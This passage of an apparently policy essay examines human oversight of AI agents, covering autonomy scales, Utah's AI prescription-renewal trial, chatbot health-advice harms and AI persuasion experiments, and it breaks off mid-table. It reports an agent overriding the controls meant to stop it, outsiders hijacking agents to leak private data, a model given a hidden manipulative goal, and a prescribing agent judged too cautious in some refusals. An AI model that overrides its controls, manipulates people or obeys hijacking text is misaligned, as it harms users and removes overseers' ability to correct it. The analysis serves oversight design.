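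Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue, and pausing an agent at important moments so that reviewers have to think. They also suggest planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Anthropic's study did. Without such tests, an organization knows only that someone approved an output. It could also plant correct outputs that look odd, to estimate how often reviewers wrongly override the agent.

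### Ben Green's argument and the reply

Many rules require human review without requiring evidence that it works. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that they sometimes make decisions worse by overriding good advice. The policies are also written as if oversight works, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who approved the output instead of the people who built or chose the system.

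Green called this "false comfort" in a co-authored article, which the Berkman Klein Center introduces in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). In the model, the danger is that a human check raises e. If a developer expects a reviewer to catch mistakes, it may test less and release a system with more of them. Suppose the error rate doubles from 1% to 2% because everyone relies on a reviewer who catches 14% of errors. The rate of errors that get through then rises from 1% without the reviewer to 1.72% with the reviewer.

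Green's concern still applies. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in current US policy on government AI and doubts that it is enough to preserve accountability.

One argument for even a weak check is that it makes someone responsible for the outcome. A named official who has to sign a decision may take more care, and the person affected knows whom to ask for an explanation. But responsibility improves decisions only if the official has the means to make them well. An employee with 30 seconds per case and no access to the underlying data can be blamed for an error they had no real chance to prevent. Responsibility would do more good if it fell on the developer, who can fix the software, or on the manager who sets the workload.

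The other reply, that a weak check still lets someone stop the system, is stronger. A reviewer who catches only 10% of errors may still discover a fault that keeps recurring. If the same fault affects 20 outputs and the reviewer has an independent 10% chance of noticing it each time, the chance of noticing it at least once is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A reviewer who catches an error can halt the system and prevent every later error of that kind. This is much less useful if the first error is irreversible, or if the reviewer misses every such error for the same reason. A person can also have the power to stop a system without having to approve every output, as is the case for most high-risk systems under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Someone who monitors the system and can shut it down provides much of the same protection, without the delays and wrong overrides that come from checking each output.

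Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could review both before the agency was allowed to adopt the system. The burden of proof would fall on the agency that wants to rely on a human check, instead of on the people whom a failed check would harm. Green does not propose simply abandoning human oversight, and acknowledges evidence of staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

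## How AI agents are graded and how requirements could scale

A regulator has to measure how much each agent leaves to people before it can set stricter requirements for agents that leave less. Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to grade or govern agents, but only some count the steps left to people.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades an agent's autonomy by the role its user plays. Its running example is an agent that researches and writes a report, using the same model and tools at every level.

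| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan or take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice | Give feedback, pause the agent, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Supply a password, approve or refuse |
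| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Read the log or switch the agent off |

This scale comes close to counting the steps a human takes. At level 2, the user can take over a task and finish it, but at level 3 they may only be able to ask the agent to change its work. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, and a level 5 agent proceeds without any confirmation.

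However, the user on this scale can be another AI system. If one agent approves payments made by another, the agent making the payments is at level 4 even though no person has seen the payments. A regulator that adopted the scale would have to require a human approver.

The levels also depend on when an agent stops for its user, regardless of how well the user responds. The Knight paper lists rubber-stamping at level 4 as an open problem. It also describes a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself. A level 5 agent might pass the test while a level 4 agent fails because it needs approval partway through. If a single click lets the level 4 agent continue, the two agents are about equally risky in practice.

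The paper separates autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for advice has high agency and little autonomy. A developer can therefore reduce risk by limiting the actions an agent can take, even if the user's role stays the same.

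### Scales and frameworks that count something else

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of the program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths that developers wrote, decides which tool to use and how, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

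This scale can rank systems very differently from a count of human steps. The iLet insulin system chooses and delivers meal doses without anyone reviewing them, but it would rank low because its engineers limited it in advance to giving insulin. A programming agent that writes and runs its own code could rank at the top even if its user approved every command. The scale is a better guide to how hard a system's actions are to predict than to whether anyone checks them.

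Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Its four parts are to assess and limit risks in advance, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable end users to act responsibly (Baker McKenzie, 2026). None of these is a level of autonomy, and a company could satisfy the first by restricting what an agent can access, without adding any human approvals.

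Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company therefore could not escape responsibility for a bad payment just by showing that its agent had acted alone.

In medicine, *Defining autonomy in medical AI* proposes levels of autonomy based on risk, which FDA's chart for generative AI also takes into account.

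### Certificates for a level of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes a way to check an agent's level. A developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. If the body's own tests supported that claim, it would issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover one combination of model, tools and environment, so a developer who added a new tool would have to renew it.

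The paper suggests finding an agent's level by first testing it with no human help. If the agent completes enough of the test tasks alone, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. Its level depends on the least help it needed.

This test partly measures ability, which the paper treats as separate from autonomy. An agent that never asks permission and fails half its tasks could get a low autonomy level because it needs help to succeed, even though nothing in its design makes it wait for that help. A safety regulator should worry more about this agent than a competent one at the same level. Testers would also need to record how often an agent acted when it should have stopped.

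The certificate is mainly a label. The paper suggests testing long-term planning more rigorously at levels 4 and 5, but says little about what else a developer should have to do. A regulator could demand more evidence before release, require a substitute for each human step the developer removes, or let the developer remove steps gradually as evidence accumulates.

### More evidence before release

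European law already puts closed-loop insulin systems in class III, which requires more evidence before release. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI systems that prescribe drugs should meet standards like those for human doctors, who spend years in training and testing. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Bressman doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants the data first.

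The amount of testing rises quickly with the level of safety that a regulator wants. By the rule of thumb used earlier for insulin trials, n tests without an error put the upper limit of the true error rate at about 3/n. The number of error-free tests needed is therefore:

to show fewer than 1 error in 100: 3/0.01 = 300 tests

to show fewer than 1 error in 10,000: 3/0.0001 = 30,000 tests

A developer can run 30,000 simulated tasks fairly easily if another program can check whether each result is right. Testing 30,000 prescriptions is much harder because the harm from a wrong one may take months to appear.

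Evidence from before release also applies only to the system and conditions the developer tested. If the developer changes the model a month later, the old results may no longer hold. As with insulin, requiring more evidence before release also keeps people doing the task by hand for longer, even if they do it badly. Requiring more makes the most sense where errors are irreversible and the tests closely resemble real use.

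### A control for each step removed

FDA's special controls for insulin software suggest another approach. For each human step a developer removes, the regulator can identify what the person did and require something else to do it.

This example is invented. A clerk at a small company pays a packaging supplier. Without an agent, the clerk finds the invoice in the company's email, compares it with the order, enters the payment at the bank and sends it. A fraudster then sends a copy of a genuine $4,800 invoice with a different bank account number. The table applies the Knight Institute's five levels to this case, and each control also applies at the levels in the rows below it.

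| Level | What the agent does | Human step lost | Control that replaces it | What happens to the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Finds the invoice when asked | Searching the email | A log of messages found and skipped | The clerk handles it and may notice the new account |
| 2. Collaborator | Also compares it with the order and proposes payment | Comparing the documents | An automatic match with order and delivery records | It passes the match, but the clerk may notice the account number while typing it |
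| 3. Consultant | Also prepares the payment and makes changes the clerk requests | Typing in the details | A list of approved payees and their accounts | The payment system blocks it |
| 4. Approver | Also sends payments, but asks first above set limits | Reviewing and sending small payments | Spending limits of $1,000 per payment and $2,000 a day without approval | The list blocks it; if the list failed, the clerk would have to approve it |
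| 5. Observer | Sends all payments | Approving large payments | A one-day reversal window, a total limit of $10,000 a day and a fallback that stops payments | The list blocks it; if the list failed, the clerk could still stop it that day |

The list of approved payees probably catches this fraud better than the clerk does, because software compares every digit of the account number every time. But this check works only if the agent cannot change the list. Otherwise the fraudster could write that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent might update the account itself. A human should therefore still add payees, preferably after the clerk calls the supplier on a number the company already had.

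A fraudster could easily get around a limit on each payment by sending five false invoices for $900 each. The daily limit at level 4 would let two of them through, for a loss of $1,800, before the agent had to ask the clerk.

At level 5 the log becomes more important, because the reversal window helps only if someone notices the problem in time. During the window the money has not left the bank, and switching the agent off cancels every payment still waiting. If the other controls fail, the most the company can lose is roughly:

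daily limit × (days until someone notices − days in the window)

Suppose the agent starts making false payments on Monday. If the clerk reads the log at the end of Friday, the loss could reach $10,000 × (5 − 1) = $40,000. If the clerk reads it at the end of each day and spots the problem, the loss is $10,000 × (1 − 1) = $0. Reading a log is much less work than approving every payment, but a person still has to do it.

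The fallback is simpler here than in an insulin system because stopping does little harm. If the agent cannot reach the payee list, it can leave the invoices for the clerk, and the supplier gets paid a day late.

These controls apply to every payment, including those the agent makes at night. A level 5 agent with these controls could be safer than a level 4 agent whose only safeguard is a busy clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen, but a regulator that looked only at the level would judge the level 5 agent to be riskier.

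As with insulin, though, no control can use information that the system never receives, such as a manager's dispute with the supplier that only the clerk remembers. Controls that rely on the same information can also fail together. If someone enters a false order and a false delivery, the invoice will pass the automatic match.

Requiring a perfect substitute could also be too strict. In Anthropic's test, people missed most of the dangerous commands, so an automated check that stopped half of them would have been a large improvement. A regulator should compare how much a control catches with how much people actually catch, and then decide whether even the better result is good enough.

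### How Utah is removing the doctor in stages

A developer can also keep the human step at first, measure how the system performs, and then gradually phase it out. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two extensions, if the agency that regulates the field agrees.

The first medical trial began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose AI agent renews existing prescriptions. The agent confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database and asks about their medical history. It then approves the renewal or refers the patient to a doctor. The agent can renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The list of drugs excludes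 controlled substances and, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, pain management drugs, ADHD medications and injectables.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the agent sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews them soon afterward. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. In the second phase, the doctor can no longer stop a wrong renewal from being sent but still has a good chance of correcting it early. That is a reasonable compromise for a drug the patient has already taken for months, though less so if their condition has just changed.

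### Whether 250 prescriptions are enough

The number of renewals that doctors must review before release has changed. At first, the agent could move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The threshold is now 250 for each group of medications, and the office must still approve the move. Fortune (2026) had described the threshold as 250 per category from the start.

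The change matters because 250 prescriptions spread over 190 drugs is an average of only 1.3 per drug, so doctors might never have seen the agent renew some of the riskier ones. Even with 250 per group, if doctors found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a 1.2% error rate, 20,000 unreviewed renewals would include 240 serious errors, though the true number could be far lower.

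### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Agreement rose to 97% when a renewal was counted as appropriate if either doctor accepted it.

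The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks. The second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the extra review could only raise the rate. If a second doctor had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, they might have questioned some of them. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information that the agent had collected. If the agent failed to ask about a symptom, both doctors could wrongly agree with it.

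The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that the doctors agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that much of their disagreement with the agent reflects ordinary differences between doctors. The comparison does not show how many bad renewals the doctors would catch. Measuring that would require deliberately including some bad renewals among those they review.

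The agent declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. One of the founders said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That would help patients who faced needless delays, but it would also change the system the doctors had been testing. Agreement rates from before the adjustment would be weak evidence about the extra renewals, where the agent had previously been unsure. A sensible rule would restart the count after such a change, much as an autonomy certificate would need renewal.

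About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The worst disagreements between the agent and its reviewers fell into a minor-to-moderate risk category. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

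### Objections to the trial

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the program. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. The state refused to suspend the program because a doctor was still approving every renewal. This addressed the concern about immediate danger but not the board's concern about the later phases.

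Alan Smith, the board's chair, told Perrone that patients' conditions have often changed when they return after six months. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It adds that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use without a doctor's approval.

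These objections are strongest where a doctor would actually have examined the patient or their record. A doctor who renews prescriptions in bulk may notice no more than the agent does, and the agent has at least asked about side effects. But the trial does not compare its patients with similar patients who went to a doctor, so it cannot show how the agent compares with a doctor. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat.

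Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has argued that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone, according to TechTarget. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves injured patients' existing legal remedies. The office now says that each company must carry malpractice insurance or insure itself, and that every prescription goes out under a licensed doctor's name. In the later phases that doctor may never have read the prescription, so the insurance probably protects patients more than the doctor's name does.

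Utah also cannot waive federal law. Doctronic considers its system part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think it is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought that permission.

Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors were still reviewing every renewal seven months after the launch. The company's first term ran until October 2026, and the state must approve any extension. Utah has therefore been slower to remove the doctor than the original plan might suggest. This favors regulating in stages, because a regulator can wait when the evidence is thin.

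### First prescriptions for acne

Utah has extended the approach from renewals to new prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year trial of Nolla Derm, an app that prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week.

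The app can choose only from preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne. These restrictions limit how bad its mistakes can be, which makes early automation easier to defend. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy attaches duties to each stage of trials like this one, although its description differs from the schedule for Nolla in some details:

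| Stage | Who reviews prescriptions | Condition or duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Two independent doctors approve each one | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases before moving on |
| After release | Doctors review them weekly | Regular reports on agreement, referrals and complaints |
| Sampling | Doctors audit at least 10% each month | Immediate full review of any reported harm or clinical disagreement |

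A hard stop is a situation, such as pregnancy, in which the app must not prescribe by itself. Counting missed hard stops is a better test than the agreement rate, because a regulator can decide in advance which cases the app has to refuse. A 95% agreement rate leaves 5 disputed prescriptions in 100, which could all be harmless differences of opinion or could include a dangerous mistake.

The state can also restore the human step. A company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and the app then returns to full review by doctors. This is an important advantage over a one-time approval, but it only works if the company has enough doctors. If an app had grown to 1,000 prescriptions a day, the two or three doctors who had been auditing 10% a month could not review them all. The app would have to stop, or the doctors would have to rush. A regulator could prevent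 this by limiting the number of patients to what the available doctors could handle under full review.

### Whether anyone should remove the last step

All these approaches assume that a developer could eventually justify removing the last human step. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. Another position paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), takes a similar view.

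Their main argument is that people face more risk as they give a system more control. A language model that makes a mistake may choose the wrong tool. If it also decides what to do next, one mistake can lead to others, and if it can write and run any code, nothing limits where the mistakes lead. An outsider can also hijack an agent and make it send them private information, which they could use to damage the user's reputation or find new victims. At the extreme, an agent that can run any code might override the controls that people use to stop it.

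Mitchell and colleagues favor semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, though they recognize that more autonomous agents can do more for people, such as helping a blind person on a busy staircase. Their analysis draws on earlier research and on how companies describe and use their products. It gives good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but it does not measure how much harm occurs at each level, so it cannot show that the risks always outweigh the benefits.

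Patients did better as insulin controllers took over more of their tasks, but this does little to answer Mitchell and colleagues' objection to fully autonomous agents. They object mainly to an unlimited range of actions, and define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". An insulin controller cannot do that, however few steps are left to a human.

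*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is somewhat more open to agents working without people. It suggests that a level 5 agent may be justified if human intervention makes the results worse, or if the agent works in a closed environment where it cannot affect the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues might accept the closed environment because it is a predefined constraint. The main disagreement is about agents that act in the outside world and do better without their users' intervention.

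Programming agents already write and run code, so whether the proposed ban would cover them depends on what counts as a constraint. An agent confined to a copy of one project, with no internet access, is clearly constrained, but the same agent on an engineer's laptop, with the engineer's passwords, may not be. A regulator could write a rule about which files, networks and accounts an agent can reach, and an inspector could test it by trying to make the agent reach others. An inspector would find it much harder to check whether a person had read a command before approving it.

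## When advice does as much harm as action

The grading rule is lenient toward advisory software because a person has to carry out the advice before it can hurt anyone. That person may refuse, ask someone else or never get around to it. But this protection is weak if they can't tell good advice from bad, or if the advice sways their judgment. Waiting for a person can also be the main danger, and some mistakes would be so grave that even a small chance of someone acting on them matters.

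### The man who replaced his salt

In August 2025, doctors at the University of Washington published the case of a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning. To remove chloride from his diet, he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. *His psychosis was a mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes how he arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him and soon began hallucinating. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range, according to *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026). He spent three weeks in the hospital.

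The man had consulted ChatGPT, but he carried out every step himself. He found a seller, ordered the bromide and seasoned his food with it for three months. At three meals a day, he had about 270 chances to stop. He took none of them, because he didn't know that bromide was dangerous to eat.

ChatGPT's role in this case is less certain than many headlines suggested, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticizes the press for sensationalizing the case report. 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* quotes the report as saying the bromide was "obtained from the internet after consultation with ChatGPT". But BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that the doctors could not verify the conversation. Nobody knows whether the man mentioned food or whether ChatGPT warned him. Bromide can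 be a reasonable substitute for chloride in a cleaning product, so the same answer could be harmless to one person and dangerous to another.

When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake. But their health answers left out information, and a layperson is unlikely to notice what is missing.

Users can also know the crucial fact without seeing why it matters. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines real conversations from four countries and scores the advice with and without information about the user. In one Brazilian case, ChatGPT encouraged a user to grow closer to a relative. The advice scored 7 (negligible risk) when assessed without the user's background, but 1 when the assessment took into account that this relative had abused the user in childhood.

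The best defense of the grading rule here is that adults are responsible for what they do with information. OpenAI warns users in its terms not to rely on its output as their only source, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, and the man had three months to ask a pharmacist. Requiring a person to act also stops some bad advice from doing harm. More than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, by OpenAI's count in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Most people would probably not order an unfamiliar chemical and eat it, but an agent that bought the bromide and added it to their groceries could poison more of them.

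But responsibility mostly determines who is blamed afterward, and people seek a second opinion only if they suspect they need one. A regulator could therefore count a human step as a safeguard only when the person taking it can recognize the likely errors. The FDA's exclusion for decision support software already distinguishes professionals from patients for a similar reason. If the user can't judge the answer, the developer would need another check, such as having the chatbot ask how the user plans to use a chemical substitute before naming one.

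### When the advice changes the reader's mind

Even a knowledgeable reviewer can be a poor check if the system under review supplies the arguments. Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of how much a conversation with AI can change people's judgment.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

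The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the instructions that encouraged this also made the information less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A reviewer would therefore face at least nine inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two, and would have far more to check in the same time.

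AI can also persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. A reviewer who changed their mind this easily would be a weak safeguard, although political opinions are not the same as a decision to reject a payment or a prescription.

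Persuasion can affect whether people act, separately from what they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, some of whom talked to an AI that encouraged them to sign a real petition. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. So a system might get someone to act without changing their view of whether the action is right.

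Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied topics closer to everyday advice. Their nine studies at Google DeepMind involved 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, and covered health and finance as well as public policy. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal, and it changed participants' beliefs and behavior, though the effects differed between topics and countries. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so an inspector who only counted those tactics in transcripts could misjudge the danger.

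### Persuasion outside a paid experiment

All these researchers recruited participants and arranged the conversation for them. In a study of voters in the 2024 US presidential election, participants even knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The study included more than 2,000 Americans, and the AI shifted their preferences between candidates by only a couple of points (Scientific American).

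A field experiment suggests that the effect is much smaller in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income over eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

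| Treatment | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The hidden version had little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation.

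These results are reassuring about secret political influence, but less so about advisory software. Someone who asks an app whether to change their medication has already raised the decision, so the software doesn't need to wait for the subject to come up. But most advisory software isn't instructed to persuade the user. The risk would be greater if a developer rewarded an agent for getting its plans approved.

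Someone who doubts the advice can still refuse it or take time to ask someone else. Time does help, since in the 2025 study of UK adults only 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. But a chatbot can also affect how people respond to a second opinion. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which patients randomly given access to a chatbot were less inclined to follow their doctors' advice and found it harder to communicate with their doctors. This may not have harmed the patients, since some of the treatment could have been unnecessary.

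*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a more serious case and, unlike the bromide case, includes excerpts from the conversation. A chatbot appeared to reinforce the delusions of a man in his 30s and to contradict medical advice. Drugs had triggered the episode, but the chatbot may have made him less willing to listen to the people trying to help.

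The obvious fix is to give reviewers evidence that the system didn't write, such as the original invoice or a laboratory report. Developers could also limit how much a system writes. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues restricted AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. It was still persuasive, because those debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points. A warning may also help. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short, general warning before a conversation with a persuasive AI offered some protection.

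### A shock that waits for a bystander

In some emergencies, the human step causes the harm. During ventricular fibrillation, a common cause of cardiac arrest, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can restore a normal rhythm. An automated external defibrillator lets an untrained bystander give that shock. After the bystander attaches two pads to the patient's chest, the device analyzes the heart rhythm. If the patient needs a shock, a semi-automatic model tells the bystander to press a button, while a fully automatic model warns everyone to stand back and delivers the shock itself.

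Semi-automatic and fully automatic defibrillators both decide whether to shock, as St John, a New Zealand ambulance service, explains. A bystander who presses the button on a semi-automatic model can't review that decision because they can't read the heart rhythm. The grading rule would still set stricter requirements for the fully automatic model, whereas Europe's Rule 22 doesn't distinguish between the two.

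Müller, Poenicke and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of basic life support*, cite estimates that each minute of delay before a defibrillation shock raises mortality by 10%, and that every extra five seconds without chest compressions around a shock cuts survival by 14%.

Records from real emergencies show that the shock button could rarely prevent harm and that operators sometimes fail to press it. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,091 occasions in Amsterdam on which a defibrillator advised a shock. The advice was wrong 44 times, and only two of the resulting shocks changed the patient's heart rhythm. On 59 occasions the patient did not receive the advised shock. The operator failed to deliver it in 33 of these cases, someone removed the device in 17, and the operator switched it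 off in eight. Automatic delivery could have helped in the 33 cases, but not in those where someone had removed the device.

*Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001), an earlier study from Boston, found a similar imbalance. It covers 3,448 heart rhythm recordings and 132 errors. In 130 of the errors, a patient who needed a shock did not get one, and the researchers traced 70 of these to the operator. The other two led to inappropriate shocks, which a cautious person controlling the shock button might have prevented.

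Studies disagree about whether full automation is faster. *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators* reports that ambulance crews delivered a shock 16.6 seconds after placing the pads with fully automatic devices, and 44.3 seconds after with semi-automatic ones. More patients survived in the fully automatic group (26% against none), but the crews worked in different communities and the researchers did not assign the devices at random. The semi-automatic devices were better at detecting ventricular fibrillation.

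Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 new medical students using training defibrillators on a manikin. The students took an average of 77.5 seconds to deliver a shock with the semi-automatic version, which requires the user to press a button, and 85.2 seconds with the automatic one, which delivers the shock itself. The automatic version's built-in three-second delay explains only part of the difference. Removing a human step can confuse people who expect to have one. When the students tried again a week later, three in the automatic group looked for a shock button that wasn't there and turned the device off by mistake.

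The best reason to keep the button is that a bystander, unlike the device, can see whether someone is touching the patient. St John says the button also gives people time to stand back. But in a simulation described in *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, 85 of 90 participants failed to clear other people before delivering a shock.

In *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned untrained people to use either a fully automatic defibrillator or a semi-automatic one, which delivers the shock only when the user presses a button. A second person touched the manikin's arm. The button did not make people safer. Both people were clear of the manikin during the shock in only 34% of cases with the fully automatic device and 18% with the semi-automatic one. The researchers suggest that the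 automatic device's additional instructions may have helped.

These findings suggest replacing the button with a clear warning, a short countdown and a way to stop the shock. The device would act unless someone intervened, like the robot described earlier that gives a human a limited time to veto. The same design could suit an AI agent that freezes a bank card when it detects fraud at 3 a.m. If the agent waits for the sleeping customer to approve, the thief can keep spending, whereas a phone call can undo a mistaken freeze. A regulator should therefore ask what happens if nobody responds. Acting by default makes sense when wrongly waiting is more dangerous than wrongly acting and the system, like the Amsterdam defibrillators, is rarely wrong.

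### Why severity can outweigh autonomy

The grading rule would set stricter requirements for an email agent that archives newsletters without asking than for a chatbot that suggests stopping an epilepsy drug, because the chatbot's user decides whether to act. But the email agent could at worst hide a newsletter that someone wanted to read, while a user who follows the chatbot's advice could be seriously harmed.

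Bad advice about epilepsy drugs could be fatal. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) covers a family's lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of a woman who, the family alleges, stopped taking her epilepsy medication after coaching from ChatGPT. In another lawsuit, a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him and accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). These are allegations, but following bad advice about an essential drug can cause this kind of harm.

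The model of a human check from earlier shows why counting steps ranks these systems wrongly. If people stop a share c of the errors, removing that check multiplies the harm from errors by 1/(1 − c):

if people stop 80% of errors: 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the harm

if people stop 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test: 1/(1 − 0.136) ≈ 1.16 times the harm

Severity can vary far more than this. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 outputs from each of four systems, and counts a lost newsletter as one unit of harm and a wrong change to an epilepsy drug as 10,000 units.

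| System | Wrong outputs | Share that people stop | Harm per error | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
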